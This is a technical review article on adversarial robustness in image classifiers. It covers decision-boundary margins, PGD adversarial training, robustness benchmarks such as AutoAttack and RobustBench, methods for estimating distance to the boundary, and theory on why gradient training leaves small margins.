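# Optimising the decision boundary for adversarial robustness in neural networks: methods, evidence and limits

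## Decision boundaries, margins and adversarial training

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Much of the research concerns image classifiers. A network that labels photographs almost perfectly can mislabel one after a change too small for a person to notice, and researchers have proposed many defences since about 2013. Some treat the weakness as a geometric problem. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions with different labels, and the borders between these regions make up its decision boundary. An input close to the boundary needs only a small change to cross it. Optimising the decision boundary means moving or reshaping it during training so that inputs end up further from it.

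### Boundaries and margins

A classifier for K classes takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and computes K numbers called logits, one for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits tie. For an input whose true class is y, the logit margin is the logit of y minus the highest logit among the other classes. The margin is positive where the prediction is correct and falls to zero at the boundary.

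An adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of a correctly classified input that the network misclassifies. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, require that the prediction differ from the true class, that the distance from the original be at most ε, and that the altered input be valid, which for images means pixel values between 0 and 1. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers usually justify their choice of ε by assuming that people would not notice a change that small, but Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, cite evidence that the common values allow noticeable changes.

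Distance here depends on a norm, a rule for measuring the length of a change δ. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget may alter every pixel value at once, each by up to ε. Under a given norm, the margin of a correctly classified input is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues write it as the length of the shortest perturbation that succeeds:

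$$d_\theta(x,y)=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{j\neq y} f_\theta^{\,j}(x+\delta)\ \ge\ f_\theta^{\,y}(x+\delta)$$

Here fʲ is the logit for class j, and θ denotes the network's parameters. If the margin exceeds ε, no adversarial example exists within the budget; otherwise one does, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

The margins of a linear classifier can be calculated exactly. Suppose a classifier with two input coordinates has the score w·x + b, where w = (3, −4) and b = 0, and assigns inputs with positive scores to class A and those with negative scores to class B. For members of class A, the score is the logit margin. The input x = (2, 1) belongs to class A and has a score of 6 − 4 = 2. Its ℓ2 margin is the score divided by the Euclidean length of w, or 2/5 = 0.4, and the nearest boundary point is (1.76, 1.32). An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget should instead move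 both coordinates equally, decreasing the first and increasing the second. Each unit of movement lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so the ℓ∞ margin is 2/7, or about 0.29.

The divisor depends on the norm used to measure the margin. For an ℓp margin, it is the dual norm of w, which is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so q = 2 for ℓ2 and q = 1 for ℓ∞. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for the speed at which a deep network's decision boundary moves relative to an input during training. The formula uses the same dual norm, but the gradient of the logit margin at the nearest boundary point replaces w from the linear case.

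Multiplying the weights by 10 raises the score of x from 2 to 20. The length of w also rises tenfold, so the margins stay at 20/50 = 0.4 and 20/70 ≈ 0.29, and every input keeps its label. A logit margin is therefore not a distance. In a deep network, the slope of the logits also varies across the input space, and Xu and colleagues warn that an input with a larger logit margin than another may not be farther from the boundary. This matters because some training methods use the logit margin as a substitute for the distance, which takes more computation.

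### Standard adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts θ to lower the average of a loss L over the training data. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class, after a function called softmax has turned the logits into probabilities. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this objective:

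$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation within ε that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then trains the network on the perturbed input. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

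$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each coordinate raises the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's magnitude, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step α. If a coordinate is then more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit.

In the linear example, lowering the score of x = (2, 1) raises its loss, so the signs are (−, +). With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the first step leads to (1.9, 1.1), where the score is 1.3. The second gives (1.8, 1.2) and a score of 0.6, and the third gives (1.7, 1.3) and a score of −0.1, which makes it an adversarial example. With ε = 0.25, the projection would hold the third point at (1.75, 1.25), where the score is 0.25 and still on the correct side. Further steps would change nothing, because the input's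 ℓ∞ margin of 0.29 is larger than ε.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues started each attack from a random point near the image and took 7 steps of size 2 within ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They also tried training on the fast gradient sign method, which needs less computation because it takes a single step of length ε. At large ε, the networks overfitted to these one-step examples and had no robustness against PGD. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst perturbed input is a valid direction for training θ if the loss is smooth and the inner problem is solved exactly. Deep networks meet neither condition, so the support for the procedure is experimental: the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

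The resulting network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture had reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training. When Croce and Hein attacked the released model with stronger methods in 2020, its accuracy was 44.04%, close to the original figure. "Standard adversarial training" below means this procedure, which runs PGD within the same fixed ε for every example.

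### One budget for every input

Adversarial training with a single ε uses the same perturbation budget for every input, regardless of its distance from the decision boundary. For example, with a budget of 8/255, if a training image has an ℓ∞ margin of 30/255, every point within the budget is already classified correctly, yet training continues to lower the loss there. If the margin is only 1/255, the perturbation with the highest loss probably lies well past the boundary, and lowering the loss at that point does not necessarily move the nearest part of the boundary away from the image.

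Ding and colleagues prove how adversarial training affects an input's margin, meaning its distance to the decision boundary, when the loss is the negative of the logit margin. If an update lowers the highest loss within ε of the input, the nearest point where the loss reaches the old maximum moves farther away. If ε equals the margin, that point is on the decision boundary, so the margin grows. If ε is smaller than the margin, the point lies short of the boundary, and the update raises a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, the point lies past the boundary, and the update raises only an upper bound, so the margin may shrink.

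Their experiment fits the theorem. They followed 500 CIFAR-10 training images under the ℓ2 norm with ε = 2.5. At the end of standard adversarial training, 37.8% of the images still had estimated margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% under a method that sets ε separately for each image. A budget of 2.5 is five times the usual ℓ2 test budget, so the experiment probably overstates how much standard training neglects small margins at common settings. However, Xu and colleagues found something similar in 2023 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They took two partly trained networks, applied one step of adversarial training to a batch of images, and calculated which way the boundary moved. Among images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to the image in 28.8% of cases for one network and 29.4% for the other, even though the step used those images. A single step cannot show whether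 the images regain the lost distance later in training.

### Measuring robustness

Most of the results in this field come from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, about 3% of the range of a pixel value, and the usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5. The two are not interchangeable, because a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors pick out nearly all the altered images, and that findings on such small images do not carry over to larger ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses 8/255.

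Researchers report a network's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under any perturbation of size up to ε, which is the share of images with a margin above ε. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is generally intractable, so researchers run attacks and count the images still labelled correctly. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples, this count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

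The bound can be very loose when a network suffers from gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines this as a local gradient that does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. In the linear classifier, it can arise without any change in the boundary. The gradient of the classifier's cross-entropy loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. At a score of 2, this factor is 0.12. Multiplying the weights by 100 reduces it to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient sign to follow and stays at its starting point, although both margins are unchanged.

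Croce and Hein found gradient masking in a published CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. The network correctly labelled 79.67% of the test images under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under a combination of attacks. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective. Masking was common in earlier work too. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. They found no masking in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Their list of warning signs includes a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, and an attack without gradients that beats one with full access to the network.

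AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced as a minimal test for any new defence, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that divides one difference between logits by another, so that multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
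- FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a wrong label.
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the network's output scores and needs no gradients.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on it. In the 2020 tests of 49 published networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, lists a network called MeanSparse at 75.28% robust accuracy, but an attack adapted to the network's design lowered this to 73.10%.

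On the same leaderboard, a network with ordinary training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The original network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% and 44.04%, and the top entry, from 2024, has 93.68% and 73.71%. Robust networks still tend to have lower clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average loss of 7.59 points for 96 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, relative to ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The 30-point rise in robust accuracy since Mądry and colleagues is harder to attribute, because the top network is also much larger and its training used 300 million additional synthetic images. A method that enlarges margins may likewise score well because of its data, its size or a weakness in the attack. Testing whether acting on the boundary itself improves on standard adversarial training therefore requires holding these factors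 equal.

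## Measuring how far an input lies from the boundary

Robust accuracy is the share of images whose margins exceed a single perturbation budget. Researchers need the margins themselves to see whether a training method has moved the boundary, but for a deep network they can usually only estimate them.

### Why attacks give only upper bounds

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is linear, and finding the nearest boundary point is an easy optimisation problem. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, and an exact solver must rule out a closer boundary point in every pattern that nearby inputs can produce. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit of exact solvers at about 100,000 activations.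 The wide residual networks common on RobustBench exceed this limit.

An attack avoids this search by looking for a single misclassified point. A straight line from a correctly classified image to a misclassified point must cross the boundary, so the margin is at most the length of that line. A better attack can lower this upper bound, but never below the true margin. A failed attack gives no bound. Lower bounds require a proof, which is the aim of certified training.

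### Searching for the nearest boundary point

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published the DeepFool attack in 2016. It treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, give the ℓ2 step from point xᵢ as:

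$$\delta_i=\frac{|f^{\,l}(x_i)-f^{\,k}(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f^{\,l}(x_i)-\nabla f^{\,k}(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\big(\nabla f^{\,l}(x_i)-\nabla f^{\,k}(x_i)\big)$$

Here k is the class the network predicted for the original image, and l is the rival class whose linearised boundary is nearest. The step requires the gradient of every class's logit, so on CIFAR-10 it takes about ten backward passes, compared with one for a PGD step. For a linear classifier, a single step reaches the nearest point on the boundary exactly. In the earlier example, it moves the input from (2, 1) to (1.76, 1.32), a distance of 0.4.

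DeepFool can overshoot a curved boundary. Suppose class A fills the ellipse where the score 1 − x₁²/4 − x₂² is positive, and an input lies at (1, 0.5). Its true ℓ2 margin is 0.350. The score is 0.5 and the gradient is (−0.5, −1), so DeepFool moves the input by (0.2, 0.4) to (1.2, 0.9). The score is now −0.17, so the label has changed and the attack stops with a margin estimate of 0.447, which is 28% too large.

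Bisection along the attack direction removes most of this error. It starts with a correctly classified point and a misclassified one, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half whose ends have different labels. Each test takes one forward pass and halves the remaining uncertainty, so ten tests locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the original distance between the points. For the ellipse, bisection along DeepFool's direction gives 0.353. The remaining error of 0.003 comes from the direction, which bisection cannot change. With 3,072 pixel values instead of two coordinates, the direction can be wrong in many more ways.

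The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, corrects its direction at each step. Like DeepFool, it linearises the boundary around the current point, but it then projects both the current point and the original input onto this linear approximation, going 5% past it each time. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections, with at most a tenth of the weight on the projection of the original input. If the new point is misclassified, FAB records its distance from the original and moves the point a tenth of the way back before continuing. In the ellipse example, the first step gives a distance of 0.470 and the second gives 0.354. Unlike DeepFool, FAB also builds the limits on pixel values into its projections. The basic version needs every class's gradient at each step, so 100 steps on CIFAR-10 take about 1,000 backward passes.

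The Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN), which measures ℓ2 distances, needs only one gradient per step. It controls the length of the perturbation separately from its direction:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current point, scale it to a chosen step length, and add it to the perturbation. This turns the perturbation towards higher loss.
2. Shrink the allowed radius by 5% if the current point is misclassified, or enlarge it by 5% if it is not.
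3. Rescale the perturbation to the new radius, and restore any pixel value that has left its valid range.

The point therefore stays near the boundary while DDN improves the direction of the perturbation and then returns the shortest one that succeeded. Near a margin of 0.35, successive radii differ by about 0.02, so a few bisection tests at the end can still tighten the estimate.

The typical error of these attacks on a large network is unknown because measuring it would require the true margins, so researchers compare attacks with one another. Ngnawé and colleagues ran FAB without a distance limit and measured the share of images that were correctly classified and had estimated margins above 8/255. On average, this share differed from AutoAttack's robust accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks and by 0.48 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The comparison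 covers only one distance, and both the FAB share and AutoAttack's result are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

Another approach is to run many attacks and keep the shortest successful perturbation for each image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) do this with a large pool of attacks, then look for combinations that come close to the pool's result with fewer queries (forward plus backward passes). Under the ℓ2 norm, a combination with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 networks, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under ℓ∞, their combinations matched or beat it on at most 10 of the 13. They score attacks against the best result in the pool, so an adversarial example that every attack misses would not lower any attack's score.

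### Margins during training

Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track how margins change during training. Their main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. After each epoch, they estimated the average ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances to the boundary for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The averages include misclassified images, for which the distance is to the nearest point where the predicted label changes.

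Before training, the boundary lay very close to the images. The average distance jumped in the first epoch and then declined, quickly at first and more slowly later. Training and test images were at similar distances from the boundary throughout. A densely connected network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, showed a smaller decline. The abstract also mentions CIFAR-10, but the paper leaves those results to a later version.

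Mickisch and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, replacing half of each batch with PGD examples. The average distance on Fashion-MNIST still fell slightly, but it stayed much higher than under ordinary training. On MNIST it rose, and the average ℓ2 distance ended at nearly twice its level under ordinary training, even though the PGD attack used in training was an ℓ∞ attack. Under both kinds of training, misclassified images lay closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they moved closer as training went on. The researchers suggest that reducing the loss moves the boundary towards misclassified images, which corrects some of them. These newly correct images start very close to the boundary and lower the average distance for correct images.

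The researchers doubted that either overfitting or a lack of network capacity explained the overall decline in margins. Test error was still falling while the margins shrank, which is hard to reconcile with overfitting. They argued that capacity was not the cause because the same architecture kept larger margins under adversarial training. This second argument is weaker, since a network can gain margin by giving up accuracy.

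Their estimates are rough. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added Gaussian noise and tried again until it succeeded, which can produce unnecessarily long perturbations. They also define DeepFool on softmax probabilities, which level off as the network becomes confident. In the linear example, using probabilities instead of logits lengthens DeepFool's first step from 0.40 to 0.73. If the experiments also used probabilities, the overestimate would have grown with confidence during training, so it could not have caused the decline.

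### Distance and curvature around test images

A single margin describes the boundary in one direction. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured it in many directions around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that every network in the study classified correctly. For each image they searched for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one orthogonal to it, and so on until they had 50 mutually orthogonal directions. They also sampled 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by the first n perturbations and used bisection to find the boundary along each.

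They compared two copies of a 50-layer residual network, ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The study reports accuracy at several perturbation lengths, and the figures match shares of the 100 images multiplied by each network's clean accuracy, 95.25% and 90.83%. Dividing by clean accuracy gives the number of images for which the boundary lies beyond each length:

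| ℓ2 length | Nearest direction, ordinary training | Nearest direction, adversarial training | Tenth direction, ordinary training | Tenth direction, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

The median estimated margin thus lies between 0.1 and 0.25 after ordinary training, and between 0.5 and 1 after adversarial training. (The abstract says that distances "reduce" after adversarial training, but the results show an increase.) The figure at 0.5, 72 of the 100 images, is close to a separate measurement. Ngnawé and colleagues list an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the same software library, with the same clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 69.24% at a budget of 0.5, or 76% of its correctly classified images.

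After ordinary training, the median distance in the tenth direction is still below 0.25, so an attacker can cross the boundary with small changes in many separate directions. If the nine boundaries between an image's class and the other classes were flat, and pixel values had no limits, an exact search would find at most nine orthogonal directions that cross a boundary. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image. In directions between these, the distance also grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large connected regions, contrary to an early hypothesis that they are isolated points. Their averages leave out directions in which the boundary lies beyond the valid pixel range, so the plotted distances understate the average distance to the boundary. The omitted directions were up to 60% of the samples for the ordinary network and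 up to 40% for the adversarially trained one.

They then measured curvature at boundary points for 50 of the images, using ten directions per image. The principal curvatures at a point describe how sharply a surface bends along a set of perpendicular directions. A flat surface has curvatures of zero, and a sphere of radius r has a curvature of 1/r in every direction. On CIFAR-10, the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one fewer than the number of pixel values. Computing them requires second derivatives, which do not exist at every point in ReLU networks, so the researchers trained networks with a smooth activation function for these measurements.

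Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The difference was clearest in the subspaces the attack had found. In random subspaces, both networks' boundaries were much flatter and differed less. All the boundary points had some positive and some negative curvatures. After ordinary training, the average curvature near an image tended to be negative, which in the study's convention means that the boundary bows outward. The study presents the curvatures only as graphs, so it gives no single figure for the flattening. It also doesn't show whether flattening causes larger margins or only accompanies them, which matters for training methods that penalise curvature.

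Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas were wrong, and test them on spheres, whose curvature is known. On a circle of radius 0.1, where the correct curvature is 10, the formula from Poole and colleagues (2016) has an average error of 5. However, one extra zero would cause exactly this error, because the formula returns two values where a circle has only one curvature. An extra zero would also explain all the formula's other errors in the test, so earlier measurements made with it may need little correction. Another formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli (2019), has smaller errors than the Poole formula at a radius of 0.1 but far larger ones at radii of 1 and 10, which an extra zero cannot explain.

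The researchers also find that the training method affects distance and curvature much more than the architecture does. They repeated the distance measurements on a larger network, WideResNet-70-16. The two architectures had nearly the same distances after ordinary training, and the larger network had greater distances after adversarial training, but that gap was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. The curvature patterns were similar too, although the researchers used only ten images and eight directions for the larger network. The evidence covers two related architectures, with one training run for each CIFAR-10 network. The two adversarially trained networks came from different research groups and had different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

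### When the logit margin gives the same ranking

Finding a boundary point for every image can take thousands of passes through the network, whereas the logit margin takes one. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if the two measures rank all inputs in the same order:

$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1)\le d_{\text{in}}(x_2)\iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1)\le d_{\text{out}}(x_2)$$

Here d_in is the distance to the boundary and d_out is the gap between the two highest logits, which equals the logit margin when the prediction is correct. They prove that this property is necessary and sufficient for identifying vulnerable inputs by their logits. If it holds, then for every ε some threshold on d_out separates the inputs within distance ε of the boundary from the rest. If it fails, d_out ranks at least one pair of inputs in the wrong order, and no threshold can separate that pair correctly for an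 ε between their distances.

Real networks satisfy the condition only approximately. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.75 means that the two measures rank 87.5% of image pairs in the same order. The researchers estimated distances with FAB for 10,000 test images per network. For 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.82, and a network with standard adversarial training had a τ of 0.75. On CIFAR-100, 13 networks had values from 0.74 to 0.85.

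The logit margin ranked images much less consistently in two CIFAR-10 networks, with τ at 0.28 and 0.43. Ding and colleagues had trained one and Xu and colleagues the other, both with methods that enlarge margins directly. A logit threshold that detected 95% of the images with margins below 8/255 also flagged about 83% of the robust images, compared with 23% for the network with standard adversarial training. The network from Xu and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 63.89%, among the highest in the comparison, so low robustness does not explain the result. Two networks are too few to show that enlarging margins always breaks the ranking, and another network from Ding and colleagues, trained for the ℓ2 norm, reached a τ of 0.66. Still, the logit margin is a poor way to judge methods designed to move the boundary.

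The ranking can fail because the slope of the logits varies across a deep network's input space. Ngnawé and colleagues propose that the ranking holds when the layers before the last scale distances to the boundary by roughly the same factor everywhere. Limiting the steepest slope does not guarantee this, because slopes below the limit can still differ.

The two inconsistent networks retain some information about distance in their internal features. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 training images to predict measured margins from these features. Its predictions raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. For margin-consistent networks, they also estimated robust accuracy on the whole test set by attacking only 500 images, which were enough to choose a logit threshold.

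Later work on related measures does not settle how widely the result holds. Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, applied the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours. They reported Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, but these describe the alignment between the network's features and its logits, not between logits and distances in the input space. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) considers whether predictions flip under chosen perturbations such as Gaussian noise, rather than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

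### Common errors

A weak attack overstates margins, and by different amounts for different networks. One cause is gradient masking, which can stall DDN when the logits are large because DDN follows the cross-entropy gradient. DeepFool and FAB, applied to logits, divide a difference between logits by the norm of its gradient, so multiplying all the logits by a positive constant does not affect their estimates. They can still fail on networks whose gradients are misleading in other ways. A sensible check is to run attacks of different kinds, keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image, and add steps until the estimates stop falling. If every attack fails on an image, its margin is unknown. Leaving the image out would lower the average, and recording the search limit as its margin would imply a bound that the attacks have not established.

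Random noise is an even weaker test of the margin. Near a flat boundary, only the part of a perturbation perpendicular to the boundary changes the input's distance from it. For a random direction among 3,072 pixel values, that part is typically about 1/55 of the perturbation's length, so the noise must be about 55 times longer than the margin to reach the boundary. A network can therefore withstand heavy noise even when its margins are tiny.

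A high mean margin can also hide images that lie close to the boundary. If 100 images all have margins of 9/255, the mean is 9/255 and robust accuracy at 8/255 is 100%. If half have margins of 1/255 and half have margins of 19/255, the mean rises to 10/255 but robust accuracy falls to 50%. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 above, 40 images had estimated margins above 1, but five others lay within 0.1 of the boundary.

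Scionis and colleagues recommend plotting robust accuracy against ε. The curve shows the share of images whose margin exceeds each distance, and the area under it is the mean margin if misclassified images count as zero. Two networks' curves can cross, so which network ranks higher can depend on the ε chosen. When Scionis and colleagues changed ε from RobustBench's usual ℓ2 value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

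## Why ordinary training leaves small margins, and what enlarging them should gain

Measurements by Paiton and colleagues showed that ordinary training leaves images very close to the decision boundary. The cross-entropy loss has no term for distance, but for linear classifiers, gradient descent on this loss still finds the largest possible margin. Theorems published since 2022 explain why deep networks can behave differently.

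### Linear classifiers

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier whose training objective is the margin itself. With labels y = ±1 and training data that a flat boundary can separate, it solves:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

The constraints hold the smallest score at 1, so the input nearest the boundary has an ℓ2 margin of 1/‖w‖. Minimising ‖w‖ therefore maximises the margin. Only the nearest inputs, called support vectors, determine the solution.

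Gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, reaches the same boundary without any constraints. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2018 proof by Soudry and colleagues. Once every training input is on the correct side, lengthening w lowers the loss further, so w grows without limit. An input with a large score s has a loss of about e⁻ˢ, so the inputs with the smallest scores dominate the gradient. Suppose two inputs lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. When w has length 10, their scores are 10 and 20, and the nearer input contributes about 22,000 times as much to the loss. Further updates therefore turn the boundary away from the nearest inputs. This happens slowly. According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky,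 Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), the remaining shortfall shrinks as 1/ln t after t steps, so squaring the number of steps only halves it.

### Why the result does not carry over to deep networks

In a linear classifier, w is both the set of parameters and the slope of the score across the input space. A deep network's parameters and slopes are different things, and the known theorems concern the parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, build on one such theorem, from Lyu and Li and from Ji and Telgarsky. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. Two-layer ReLU networks have this property. The theorem assumes gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a loss low enough to guarantee that every training input is on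 the correct side. The direction of the parameter vector θ then converges to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be even a local optimum. The problem resembles the SVM's, but it minimises the length of θ instead of the slope of the output. It therefore favours a large output relative to the size of the parameters, which need not mean a large distance to the decision boundary in input space.

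Vardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with d inputs, half in each class. Input i has the value √d in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. Two networks, each with one neuron per input, give every input a score of 1 or −1. In the first network, neuron j has weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1, so it is active only near xⱼ. In the second, the weights are xⱼ/d and the bias is zero. For d = 1,000, the squared length of the parameters is 2,004 in the first network and 1,001 in the second, which makes the second better by the measure gradient flow favours. But its margins are about 1.4, compared with 15.8 in the first network.

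The second network is fragile because, at any training input, all the neurons for other inputs are exactly at their thresholds. A small step in 500 directions at once activates the 500 neurons of the opposite class, whose small contributions together cancel the score. An SVM would do no better here. Its margin on these data is exactly 1, the most any flat boundary can achieve.

The example compares two networks but does not show where training ends. Vardi and colleagues address this with a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks of any width. It assumes m training inputs of length √d, with at least a fixed share in each class. The inputs must also be nearly orthogonal, meaning that m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. At every KKT point, a single vector z then flips the label of every training input when subtracted from one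 class and added to the other. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m), so if m is proportional to d, it stays below a constant however large d becomes. A network with one neuron per input has margins of order √d on the same data.

The proof takes z proportional to the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the training set and follows its effect on an input from the positive class:

1. The KKT conditions make each neuron's weights a weighted sum of training inputs. Near-orthogonality then forces every training input to have a score of exactly 1 or −1.
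2. Subtracting z does not increase the output of any neuron that supports the positive class, because the weights of such a neuron have a nonnegative inner product with z.
3. The same step pushes up the input to every neuron that supports the negative class. The first part of the step brings any inactive ones to their thresholds, and the rest raises their total output by at least 2. The score falls from 1 to −1 or below.

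Because the score is sensitive to all m directions, the step needs a component of only about √d/m in each. These components are nearly orthogonal, so their combined length is about √(d/m).

The limit on m allows only about √d/log d random inputs. Vardi and colleagues therefore also trained networks on synthetic sets of up to d^1.5 random inputs, for d up to 1,000. In every case, one perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predicted class of every input whose score was within 10% of the smallest, and these inputs made up at least 92% of the training set. The results were almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000 neurons.

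The theorem covers only training inputs, but *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new inputs from k Gaussian clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d. With high probability, every KKT point classifies almost all new inputs correctly, yet a perturbation of length about √(d/k) flips almost all of them. A network with one neuron per cluster withstands perturbations of up to √d/8. Overfitting cannot explain the fragility in this setting, because the networks generalise well. The paper compares them to a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). This classifier labels the data correctly but is sensitive to movement in k directions at once.

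These theorems show that gradient methods can cause small margins, but not that they do so on photographs, because the theorems' conditions are far from ordinary image data. At CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, Frei and colleagues' assumption allows at most nine clusters, even if the centres are exactly orthogonal and the spread is only 0.018 per coordinate. With a spread of 1 per coordinate, two clusters would need more than a million dimensions.

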